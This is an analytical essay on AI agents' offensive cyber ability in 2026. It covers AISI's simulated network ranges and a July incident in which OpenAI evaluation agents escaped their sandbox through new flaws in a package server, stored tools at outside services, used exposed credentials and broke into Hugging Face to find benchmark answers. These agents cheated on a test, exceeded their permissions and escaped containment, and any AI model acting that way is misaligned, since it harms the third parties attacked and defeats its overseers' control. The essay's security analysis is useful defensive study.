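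Current agents seem to fail both randomly and systematically. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on realistic practice networks, reports that results vary widely between runs, so an agent that fails once may well succeed on another try. It also reports that agents overlook hidden places to attack and struggle with long chains of steps after breaking in. Copies of one model are likely to overlook many of the same places, so a thousand copies would probably search little more of the network than ten.

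In a comparable case from mathematics, OpenAI announced in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had used 64 subagents for just under an hour to prove a graph theory conjecture that had been open for about 50 years. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom suggests that people had probably tried the natural approach, seen it fail and moved on, whereas the AI kept trying small variations. The proof used existing tools and had not yet been fully verified when he commented. Bloom expects more problems to be solved this way, but thinks they are likely to be a small proportion of those still open, and nobody can tell in advance which they are. Similarly, a hardened network may have a simple way in that specialists gave up on too early, or it may have none.

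The clearest test of this limit so far is Zero Energy. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. As with Astra's zero on Irregular's Elite tier, repeated failure can't prove that Sol's chance was zero, because an agent with a 1% chance would fail 12 times in a row 89% of the time. At $168 each, 300 independent runs would cost an attacker around $50,000, and they would very probably include a success if the chance per run was 1% but none if it was zero.

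The way the Astra models solved the range suggests that Sol's chance of solving it was very low. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. If every way through requires work that Sol can't do, every copy of Sol will stop at the same point. Astra may have a similar limit against harder targets, since Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on what it calls fully hardened targets.

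An agent that can't pass one barrier may still reach its goal by another route. The agents that couldn't solve their ExploitGym tasks looked for the answers on Hugging Face instead. Persistence led them to look elsewhere, but they still needed skill, because they had to find and exploit new flaws on the way.

Another agent's success can also make up for missing skill. During the July intrusion, a GPT-5.6 agent read protected data at Hugging Face with a credential it had taken from the message board. Another agent had already broken into the machine that the credential came from. A barrier that is too hard for Sol may therefore stop a thousand copies of it, but a mixed group could get past if one stronger agent leaves a password that the others can use.

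## Tests on weak and hardened simulated networks

When an agent fails to break into a real company, outsiders can rarely tell whether the defences were good or the agent just looked in the wrong place. This is easier to judge on a cyber range, a simulated network where evaluators can choose the defences, repeat the same attack and review everything the agent did. AISI has reported results on three ranges, described here from the weakest network to the hardest.

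| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated target | A small company's network | An industrial control system | The network of a company doing sensitive research |
| Planted route | 32 steps | 7 steps | None |
| Defences | Weak, with no defensive software or staff | No defensive software or staff | Hardened, with automatic protective software but no staff |
| First completed by | Claude Mythos Preview | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
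| Reported | April 2026 | May 2026 | December 2026 |

### Two ranges with a planted route

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. AISI planted a chain of weaknesses that leads from initial exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI estimated 14 hours in an earlier paper, so these figures are rough. Even at 20 hours, the average step takes less than 40 minutes, so few steps can involve long research. Much of the difficulty is in keeping track of what the attacker has found on each machine and working out how to use it.

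The range has no defensive software, and nobody monitors it. AISI also didn't penalise models for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real network.

The Last Ones is therefore close to a direct test of the view that ordinary mistakes are enough. Its builders left mistakes in the network on purpose, and the agent only has to find them and use them in the right order. No model AISI tested could do this from start to finish until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* shows that older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, however many tokens they used. So in the spring of 2026, most models still could not complete an attack on a network full of mistakes.

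In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos had finished 6 of 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, and that the newer version of Mythos did not come with a new model release. Mythos's rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still finish ahead by at least that much nearly one time in five by chance.

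Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version of Mythos had improved, because no model had finished it before. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI warned at the time that these results applied to weakly protected networks, not hardened ones. A planted route also guarantees a way through, which an attacker on a real network can't count on. Since the builders thought of every weakness on that route, finishing it doesn't show that a model can find weaknesses experts have overlooked.

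### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that the work included threat modelling, which means listing the attacks a system is likely to face and checking the design against them. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the target.

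The invented company splits its Windows accounts between three domains so that an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, which keeps their passwords off ordinary laptops, where an intruder might find them. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic to make it harder to read or tamper with.

The model started each run on an attacker's machine that could send traffic to the network, but it had no username or password. It also had no internet access, so it couldn't look up a technique or download a missing tool. AISI told it to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain and gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an intruder can often use it in place of the password itself. Anyone with this hash could control the Windows machines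 in the domain.

A model can't pass this test by falsely claiming success, because it must submit the correct hash. This matters because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But a model could still get the correct hash through an unintended shortcut.

AISI expected no publicly available model to solve Zero Energy in 2026. Two did so the first time it used the range.

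| Model | Released | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. This doesn't establish that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. But its success rate is very probably higher than the 60% that the newer version of Mythos achieved on a much weaker network.

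### Five hours or fifteen

Press reports gave two different times for GPT-6.2 Astra to break in. News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives five hours and 18 minutes, while other outlets gave about 15 hours. Both figures are correct because they describe different runs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the fastest run took the shorter time and cost about $50, and the median run took the longer time.

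The median is the better guide to what a single attempt takes. The fastest time matters more if an attacker runs several copies at once, because only one has to succeed. Someone who ran twelve copies and stopped them all when the first one finished could expect to wait roughly five hours and pay roughly $600. Twelve intruders would also be much easier to detect than one, but the range had no security team to notice them.

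Both models could carry out this break-in, but GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long as its successor and cost about two and a half times as much. OpenAI released them about two months apart, so the cost of this break-in fell quickly.

### The fault in the router

The builders intended an attacker to begin by breaking into one of the outward-facing machines. The misconfigured router let the models skip this step by disguising their traffic as coming from inside the network. According to the AISI technical report quoted by Help Net Security, the models could then reach protected internal services and domain controllers, the servers that manage each domain's accounts, though they still had no passwords.

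AISI cautiously treats the fault as an unintended head start. On a real network, it would be a misconfiguration that an intruder could find and use to get in. So although the runs are poor evidence about initial access, they show Astra exploiting a mistake that the builders didn't know about.

Because of the head start, the result overstates Astra's ability if breaking into the outer machines was the hardest part of the attack. If the hardest part was deeper inside the network, skipping the outer machines saved time but didn't reduce the skill required. Sol's failure suggests that the inner part was hard, since Sol presumably had the same faulty router and still never reached the research domain's administrator account.

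AISI plans to test how much the router fault mattered with a new version of the range that isolates the network more strongly. It will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If Astra still solves the range from outside, the fault mattered little.

The fault also counts against a possible reply from defenders of the elite-skill view, that a developer can draw a small boundary around its AI models and know every way across it. Zero Energy is small, yet specialists who spent five months on it missed an error in the device that controls traffic into the network and didn't foresee the routes that the models found. A developer's boundary could still be much stronger. Zero Energy imitates a company network full of general-purpose Windows services, whereas a boundary built to RAND's higher levels would run far less software and limit outgoing data in hardware.

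### New techniques, but not necessarily new flaws

Once the models could reach the internal services, they still had to attack them. AISI describes this work as original, experimental security research. The models drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography, and combined what they learned from different systems.

AISI's description doesn't necessarily imply elite skill, which involves finding new flaws, because a new technique doesn't always use one. Suppose that at Ostrey Pumps, one service accepts a request because it trusts a second service, and an intruder can make the second service send that request. Both programs may be working as their makers intended. Discovering this combination takes real research, but the weakness is in how Ostrey connected the two services, and no software patch would remove it. AISI's description fits this kind of attack as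 well as it fits a zero-day.

The models may also have relied partly on memory. Security researchers have written a great deal about attacking Windows networks, and a model trained on that material could adapt a published method without internet access. Sol's failure suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation, because Sol had probably learned from much the same literature. The experiments and tool-building, which were new to AISI's ranges, also suggest that the models did more than recall published methods.

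Zero Energy gives the elite-skill view mixed support. Hardening stopped Sol in every attempt, which supports the claim that hardening raises the skill required. But the view is much less reassuring if a model that customers can pay to use has that skill. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the behaviour AISI saw supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold. This outside confirmation is useful because most of the earlier evidence for the rating came from OpenAI or from a company that depends on its cooperation. It also extends the evidence from single products to a whole network.

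The router fault is a good example of the ordinary mistakes that some people expect to find even in a carefully built system and think are enough for a breach. Here it removed only one barrier, as the expired signing key did in the 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service, and the attacker then needed unusual ability to get past the rest. An agent that could only exploit the router fault would have reached well-protected services but had no password for them.

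Zero Energy gives less support to the view that persistence matters more than skill. The Astra models did work for a long time on each run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, during which a human attacker would have had to stop several times to sleep. But the Astra models didn't need many attempts, and Sol failed even with many. AISI hasn't ruled out that Sol could succeed with more time, more computing or a different setup, according to Infobae. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show whether Sol got stuck at the beginning or near the end. If it was one step short, more time or computing might well be enough.

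For a model as reliable as Astra, running many copies is mainly useful for attacking many networks. RAND's OC3 attacker could afford thousands of runs, and most would succeed if real networks resembled Zero Energy and nobody responded to the attacks. Real networks differ from Zero Energy in several ways, some of which favour the defender.

### How Zero Energy differs from a real network

AISI turned off the safeguards that stop the public versions of these models from helping with attacks. This is an important caveat when judging the threat from criminals renting Astra, who would face those safeguards. It matters less for an escaping agent, because developers and evaluators sometimes run models without the safeguards, and an agent that escaped from such a run would not have them. This isn't a remote possibility, since during a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026, AISI found that agents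 had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Two gaps in the hardening made the network easier to attack. One was that AISI switched off a set of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which keeps stored login secrets away from someone who has already taken over a machine. These protections rely on virtualization and worked badly because the range itself ran on virtual machines. Without them, an intruder who controls one computer is more likely to find a secret that opens another, so lateral movement was probably easier than it should have been.

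The other gap was that the patches dated from before September 2026. According to Diario TI, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network was missing more than two months of updates. Such delays are common, but a strictly hardened network would have had those updates.

The missing patches make it harder to tell whether the models found anything new. If a flaw became public in October and the models used it in November, a fully patched company would have been safe from it. But the models had no internet access, so unless they had learned of the flaw in training, they would have had to discover it themselves, which takes the same skill as finding a zero-day. Their use of a public flaw would therefore show that the network was less well defended, but not necessarily that the models were less skilled.

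Other features of the range probably made it harder to breach than a typical company. It had no real users, so a model couldn't deceive an employee or wait for someone to reuse a password. It had none of the forgotten servers, old accounts and half-finished projects that build up in a real organisation. It was also small, so there were fewer places for security mistakes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's Haigh said the range may be more secure than many live company networks.

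It is less clear whether the lack of cloud services made Zero Energy easier or harder to breach. Help Net Security quotes AISI as acknowledging that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today, because most organisations use outside providers to manage logins and run security tools. Some of those providers do this better than their customers could. But cloud systems have complicated permissions, and AISI's search of its own research platform showed that models can find a serious path through those too. Success on Zero Energy therefore doesn't show whether a model could breach a company that runs mostly in the cloud.

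The goal was also narrow, since a run ended once the model obtained one hash. The models didn't have to find the research, copy it out of the network or keep their access after someone changed the password. Control of the research domain would make much of that easier, but a defender who limits outgoing data could still stop the copying.

AISI's main reply to these caveats is that the result is a minimum. Based on the new behaviour it saw, AISI said the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", according to Engadget. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results. Two models also passed the test every time, so their score can't show how much harder a network they could breach.

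This argument is sound for the range as AISI ran it, but it doesn't extend to the range AISI meant to build, with a working router and Credential Guard switched on. More computing power or better software might overcome those obstacles, but nobody has reported testing this. AISI's claim sets a lower bound on what Astra can do under the test's conditions, some of which were easier than an attacker would face at a well-run company.

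NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a companion post published on the same day as AISI's results, draws its practical conclusion mostly from ordinary companies. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This is a judgement based on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, not a measurement, and he gives no figure for the share. The claim is modest given the evidence, because a model that can take over Zero Energy would very probably do well on networks with the usual old servers and unneeded permissions, at least where nobody intervenes.

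### From April to December 2026

In April 2026, the best model AISI had tested finished a weakly defended network, which had a planted route, 3 times out of 10. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released five months later, finished a hardened network, which had no planted route, in every completed run. AISI calls this a rapid advance.

The comparison has a weakness because AISI changed both the model and the test. The three models in the Zero Energy results all came from OpenAI, and AISI has not reported a Zero Energy score for any version of Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine describes the Astra models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but it infers this from results on different ranges. The inference is reasonable, since a model that often failed on The Last Ones is unlikely to have solved a much harder range. Sol and GPT-6 Astra can be compared more directly because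 both attempted Zero Energy, and OpenAI released them only about two months apart.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long human experts would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. In May, AISI wasn't sure whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump. The autumn results make a single jump less likely, and CursDeGuvernare reports that progress during 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them.

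Task length can't explain the whole change, though. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length of task that models can complete would have only slightly more than doubled between April and September. A model that can work twice as long on familiar problems would do better on The Last Ones, which has many, mostly short steps, but it wouldn't necessarily start designing experiments on services it had no known way to attack. The models seem to have gained a different ability as well as more endurance, and only one range in the series tests that ability so far.

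AISI found in July that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. An escaping agent built on such a model wouldn't need to steal any weights to run elsewhere. Haigh's forecast depends on open models catching up as quickly on long attacks against hardened networks as they have on AISI's existing tests. That is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading closed model in July, couldn't solve Zero Energy at all.

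AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", A News reports. AISI warns that, at the current pace, models may be able to solve new ranges before it has finished building them.

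## What AI agents exploited in the real intrusions of 2026

Real intrusions are better evidence than cyber ranges of which weaknesses organisations leave open, because evaluators choose most of the weaknesses on a range. But we learn less from real intrusions about what an agent could do without those weaknesses, because nobody reruns the attack with one of them fixed. The best-documented case of 2026 is the July break-in, when agents left OpenAI's evaluation environment and got into Hugging Face.

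### From OpenAI's test environment into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release, with some safeguards switched off. The agents worked in containers, which are closed-off spaces for running programs. Their main link to the outside was a shared server that ran JFrog's Artifactory and fetched software packages from the internet for them.

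The agents had already taken over this server once. According to OpenAI, on 26 June they found a previously unknown flaw that let them gain administrator rights with the ordinary credential shared by many runs. The server crashed in early July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flawed function and stopped giving new runs the shared credential, then restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent used another previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt server.

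On 9 July agents set up a base outside OpenAI, on a service that ran code for anyone without a login. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had put the service online. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, confirmed this to Reuters and said that nobody had breached Modal's own platform (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agents also kept tools and stolen data in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had found the account's credentials in an archive of publicly posted text.

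The agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host the evaluation's solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face users in one public dataset. The next day an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processes datasets. This caused a worker, one of the units that do the processing, to return some of its own files, including production credentials and source code. Eleven and a half hours later, agents used a second flaw to run commands on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

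OpenAI says its agents then went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together, in under 13 hours. Its detailed account is somewhat narrower. It describes administrator-level access, which one passage calls read-only, to one connected cluster, and a container with full rights over its host machine in another cluster.

By 13 July the agents had copied four private code repositories and taken credentials for databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and the VPN that Hugging Face's staff use to reach its internal network. They had also found at least some of what they were looking for, including a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, a related benchmark.

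OpenAI also reports that agents attacked its own systems on 19 July, and says these attacks played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents broke out of a container by adapting a public exploit for a known flaw in the Linux kernel. Agents also used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from the service where OpenAI stored them.

### The weaknesses by kind

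| Step | Date (2026) | What the agents used | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over OpenAI's package server | 26 June | A new flaw, reached with a credential that many runs shared | Zero-day and excess permission |
| Reaching the internet through the rebuilt server | 8 July | A different new flaw | Zero-day |
| Setting up a base at a Modal customer | 9 July | A service that required no login | Misconfiguration |
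| Storing tools at Organization 1 | 9 July | Credentials in a public archive | Exposed credential |
| Getting accounts that could upload to Hugging Face | 10 July | 14 credentials in one public dataset | Exposed credential |
| Reading files from a worker | 11 July | A new flaw in dataset processing | Zero-day |
| Running commands on workers | 11 July | A second new flaw in dataset processing | Zero-day |
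| Spreading to the clusters | 11–12 July | Credentials with broad rights, within a worker's reach | Excess permission |
| Taking over the package server again | 13 July | Another new flaw | Zero-day |
| Breaking out of a container inside OpenAI (separate from the chain) | 19 July | A public flaw in the operating system | Known vulnerability |

The agents used new flaws to cross the two main boundaries, out of OpenAI and into Hugging Face. Between those boundaries they relied on other people's carelessness, and once inside Hugging Face they relied on permissions. Where each kind of row occurs matters, but the number of each kind means little, because someone else could divide the same events into more or fewer steps.

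OpenAI's account of how the agents reached Hugging Face mentions no known vulnerabilities, so faster patching, the usual remedy for ordinary mistakes, probably would not have stopped them. This is evidence against the simplest form of the view that ordinary mistakes are enough for a breach.

The two flaws at Hugging Face fit the definition of a zero-day only loosely. Hugging Face didn't know about them, and no patch existed. But they were in the code and settings of one company's data pipeline, which far fewer specialists had examined than have examined browsers. SC Media's opinion piece *why human speed defense has failed* argues that the bugs that mattered were "sitting in ordinary isolation and data-processing code". Finding them took real research, but it was probably much easier than finding exploitable flaws in Chrome.

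The package server may also have been a fairly easy target. OpenAI describes at least four previously unknown flaws in the server that its agents exploited between June and July. JFrog's notes for the version that fixed them credit OpenAI staff with finding eight, according to another post by Willison (2026), though OpenAI's engineers may have found some of those when they examined the server afterwards. Even so, if so many new flaws turned up within weeks, either the attackers were very able or the product had not had the years of scrutiny that a browser gets, or both.

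*Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, from the security company Akamai, argues more strongly that ordinary skill was enough. It divides the attack into seven steps and points out that each uses a long-established technique that a tester could have reported in 2015. The techniques are old, but old techniques can exploit new flaws, and the agents needed a zero-day for the first step, exploiting a permitted network path.

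### Would the chain have stopped without each mistake?

An agent may use a weakness without needing it. If another route of similar difficulty was available, closing the first would only have delayed the agent. The July reports contain better evidence than most incident reports about whether agents needed the weaknesses they used, because agents sometimes lost one route and found another, and because many agents attacked the same systems separately.

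**The way out of OpenAI.** When OpenAI rebuilt the package server, it closed the flaw the agents had used in June and removed the shared credential. An agent was still back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations restarting. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed, so it wasn't simply open.

The repair did stop agents from becoming administrators of the rebuilt server when they tried on 9 July. They succeeded only on 13 July, using another new flaw. Fixing one flaw therefore delayed administrator access by about a week but hardly delayed the escape, which didn't require that access.

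Redesigning the package server would probably have helped more than fixing any single flaw. If it had held a fixed collection of packages and had no internet connection, none of its flaws would have led directly to the internet. An episode on 9 July supports this. An agent managed the difficult step of breaking out of its sandbox and gaining full rights on the surrounding virtual machine, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked its attempt to connect to the internet from there. It got out only by going through the package server.

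Closing the package server might not have stopped agents that could browse the web through a separate intermediary, as some runs allowed. In May, agents in an unrelated experiment used that intermediary to build a relay on Hugging Face's public platform. Closing the server would have stopped agents without this access, unless they could find a flaw in the network controls.

The agents could probably have done without the base at Modal's customer, since their relay in May did much the same job at a different company. There are many places on the internet to run a program, and an intruder needs only one that is badly protected. The agents could probably also have done without the account at Organization 1, which they used mainly for storage.

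**The 14 exposed credentials** were the most striking mistake, but probably one of the least important to the outcome. The agents needed an account that could upload a dataset. In May agents had found one exposed Hugging Face credential, and later six others, so without these 14 the agents would have looked for more. Hugging Face also lets the public register and upload datasets. An agent might have struggled to register, but the company didn't rely on registration to keep intruders out.

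Without the flaws in dataset processing, the agents would have had to find another new flaw or a more powerful exposed credential. OpenAI's report gives some reason to think they could have. On 11 July, agents found a third flaw in the same processing system, which leaked a limited part of a worker's memory. They found all three flaws that day, although only one let them run commands.

The first flaw alone exposed production credentials, and agents used one of these to obtain working cloud storage credentials before anyone had run a command on a worker. If Hugging Face had prevented commands from running but not files from leaking, the agents would probably still have taken some private data, though they might never have controlled a cluster.

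**Excess permissions** were the ordinary mistake that most clearly changed the result. Once agents could run commands on a worker, they found credentials on or near it that allowed far more than processing datasets. One credential, belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, let an agent list about 54 destinations. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials, which belong to programs rather than people, "did the heavy lifting" after entry. OpenAI's more detailed report, published later in August, supports this conclusion.

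With tighter permissions, the agents would have needed another new flaw to get from a worker to the machine it ran on, and perhaps one more to cross into a second cluster. They had already found several new flaws, so they might have managed this. Under the formula that rates a route by its hardest step, tighter permissions might not have raised the peak skill required. But they would have added hard steps, making the agents less likely to finish before the defenders shut them out.

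Tighter permissions could not have protected everything, because a worker has to read datasets to process them, and whoever controls the worker can read them too. One agent running GPT-5.6 used a worker's credential to copy a few rows from a private dataset without taking over a cluster. It is unclear how much of the test's solutions agents could have obtained this way. To download the 731-megabyte file, an agent forged a digital pass with signing material taken from Hugging Face's production systems, much as the intruders at Microsoft had done in 2023.

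Exploiting the known kernel flaw is the only step in the table that prompt patching could have prevented, and patching might have made little difference. It would have closed one way of leaving a container inside OpenAI, but on the same day other agents regained administrator rights on the package server with the leftover key material. OpenAI's timeline also shows that the 956 secrets were read more than an hour before the recorded breakout, which suggests that at least some of the damage didn't depend on the flaw.

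### Where tight permissions stopped an agent

The defenders' clearest success was against another GPT-5.6 agent. It repeated the attack that an earlier agent had devised, ran code on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine hosting that worker. The credentials let it look up the machine and the worker, but the system denied its requests to list the rest of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets.

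Agents running the research model had started from the same kind of worker and got much further by using different credentials. So Hugging Face had applied least privilege to one credential on these workers, but not to every credential an intruder could reach from them. OpenAI doesn't explain why the GPT-5.6 agent stopped. It may have given up too early, failed to notice the other credentials, or met slightly different conditions.

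The skill an agent needs therefore depends partly on how consistently a defender applies its security rules. A defender who checks only a sample of the credentials could easily miss the one that breaks a rule, which an agent could find by trying them all.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the denied agent, later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. However, it ran code in a real company's production systems after another model had found the way in. Nobody has reported whether Sol could have found it alone.

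### Was Hugging Face hardened?

In its report, OpenAI concludes from the incident that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The environment was a production one, since Hugging Face was using it to serve its customers. It is much less clear that it was hardened, and OpenAI neither defines the word nor gives a security level.

Some evidence supports the claim. The agents had to find new flaws to get in, so Hugging Face was not open to an easy public exploit, or at least not to one they preferred. Some permissions were tight enough to stop an agent. Agents got past the network restrictions on the company's code repositories only after stealing a VPN key.

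The evidence against Hugging Face's defenses comes mainly from inside its network. Its workers handled files from strangers, which made them one of the most likely places for an intrusion to start, yet an intruder on one of them could reach credentials for much more important systems. Designers of a hardened network would assume that someone will eventually take over such a worker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists stricter rules on what may run in its clusters among the changes made afterwards, so the earlier rules were presumably looser than they could have been.

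The agents at Hugging Face started on the internet, whereas a faulty router let the models start inside the network of Zero Energy, a simulated company. Hugging Face was therefore the better test of breaking in, while Zero Energy was the better test of moving through a hardened internal network. Neither result shows an agent doing both against the same well-defended organisation.

Hugging Face is also unusually exposed because it has to accept and open files made by outsiders. Its disclosure describes the data-processing pipeline, which handles these files, as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". A facility that only stores model weights can refuse such files, so an agent that could breach Hugging Face might find no comparable way in.

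OpenAI also had an interest in calling its agents' target hardened, because its own controls had failed. The published facts better fit a production environment with some strong controls and some badly excessive permissions. Many large companies fit that description, so the incident is more worrying for them, but it is weaker evidence about the best-defended facilities.

### The criticism of OpenAI's design

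Several security specialists think the incident mostly shows that OpenAI built a poor sandbox. Dandotia's *When the agent escapes* quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, another security specialist, argued that a model able to do these things had never been properly sandboxed.

Security engineer Marius Horatau makes the most detailed version of this criticism in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). He objects that OpenAI isolated the agents from one another and then gave them all access to one internet-connected server. Many runs logged in with the same credential, so the server couldn't tell them apart. An agent that turned this credential into administrator access had broken the isolation between all the agents. Horatau contrasts this with modern browsers, whose makers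 assume that someone will eventually break the sandbox and put further barriers behind it.

OpenAI may also have weakened a safer original design. A ZDNET article reposted on SoylentNews quotes Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor on the team behind ExploitGym, as writing that the test is meant to run in isolated sandboxes "with tightly restricted network access". Her team's version includes intermediaries that limit which outside services an agent can reach, but companies can substitute their own arrangements, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's later report describes a sandbox with separate containers and a virtual machine, so the article's secondhand suggestion that it may have been only a firewall appears to be wrong.

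OpenAI has since largely conceded the point in practice by adding the kinds of barriers that Horatau says were missing. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, and it bars such runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service.

The critics have shown that a better design would have demanded more of the agents, but not that the actual design demanded little. Horatau writes that almost everything OpenAI presents as a result about the model's capability is a joint property of the model and its environment. This is right, but it means that the model's ability also contributed to the result. The server gave the agents a possible way out, but they still had to find new flaws in it, twice, after their developer had closed the first.

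Williams's argument has a different problem. If any escape proves that the sandbox was inadequate, no escape can be evidence of an agent's skill, and no one can test the claim that a proper sandbox would hold. If OpenAI had built the environment as its critics recommend, the agents would probably have needed to defeat the virtual machine and then the network controls behind it. Agents defeated a virtual machine in July, but the accounts don't describe any agent directly defeating such network controls.

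None of this required more skill than the best human teams have. According to Willison, Hugging Face thinks that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and that the important difference was speed. The company thinks attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". ExploitGym includes many tasks that no model has solved, so Willison's conclusion that the best models will find an exploit "if there is one to be found" is too strong.

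### How far the accounts can be trusted

Nearly everything known about the July intrusion comes from the company whose agents carried it out and the company they broke into. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its main findings and worked with METR and Redwood Research on a separate assessment of how the models behaved. Outsiders still can't inspect the systems as they were in July.

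The two companies began investigating separately, and their accounts agree on the main points, which makes both more believable. Hugging Face published its first disclosure on 16 July, before it knew who had attacked it, and described entry through dataset processing followed by stolen credentials and lateral movement. When OpenAI contacted it four days later, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found in its own agents' storage. OpenAI's package server and the account at Organization 1 also appeared in both investigations.

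A third source, SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, is a sponsored article by a threat-monitoring company. It describes 510 files that the company recovered from two public repositories, where the agents had left them. The files include the source code of dozens of tools and cover about eight and a half hours of the same period, beginning shortly after agents first ran commands on a worker. The company has a commercial interest, but its evidence didn't pass through OpenAI or Hugging Face first.

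The published accounts changed as the investigations went on. Hugging Face's first disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code and reported the theft of "several credentials". Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) distinguished the flaw that exposed files from the one that allowed commands to run. OpenAI's August report then listed database credentials, three types of messaging credential and dozens of keys for outside services. An early disclosure is therefore a poor basis for judging how far an agent got, which matters when it is the only account available.

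The later accounts also have gaps. OpenAI doesn't explain what kind of weakness let two of its agents gain full rights on the virtual machines around their sandboxes. It may have been the most skilled thing any agent did that month if it used a zero-day in the virtual machine's defences, or one of the least skilled if it used an excess permission. The escape didn't depend on this step, because an agent had reached the internet the day before, but the step matters for judging how strong a sandbox has to be.

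### Other intrusions by AI models

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into outside organisations during safety testing. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three models were responsible: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. The breaches dated back to April and happened during evaluations that had been set up wrongly.

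By the same classification, the first weakness in these cases was the developer's misconfiguration. OpenAI's agents needed a zero-day to reach the internet in July, but Anthropic's models needed no hacking skill to leave the test if the company's error had left a connection open. The two disclosures are therefore very different evidence about what it takes to get out of a developer's environment.

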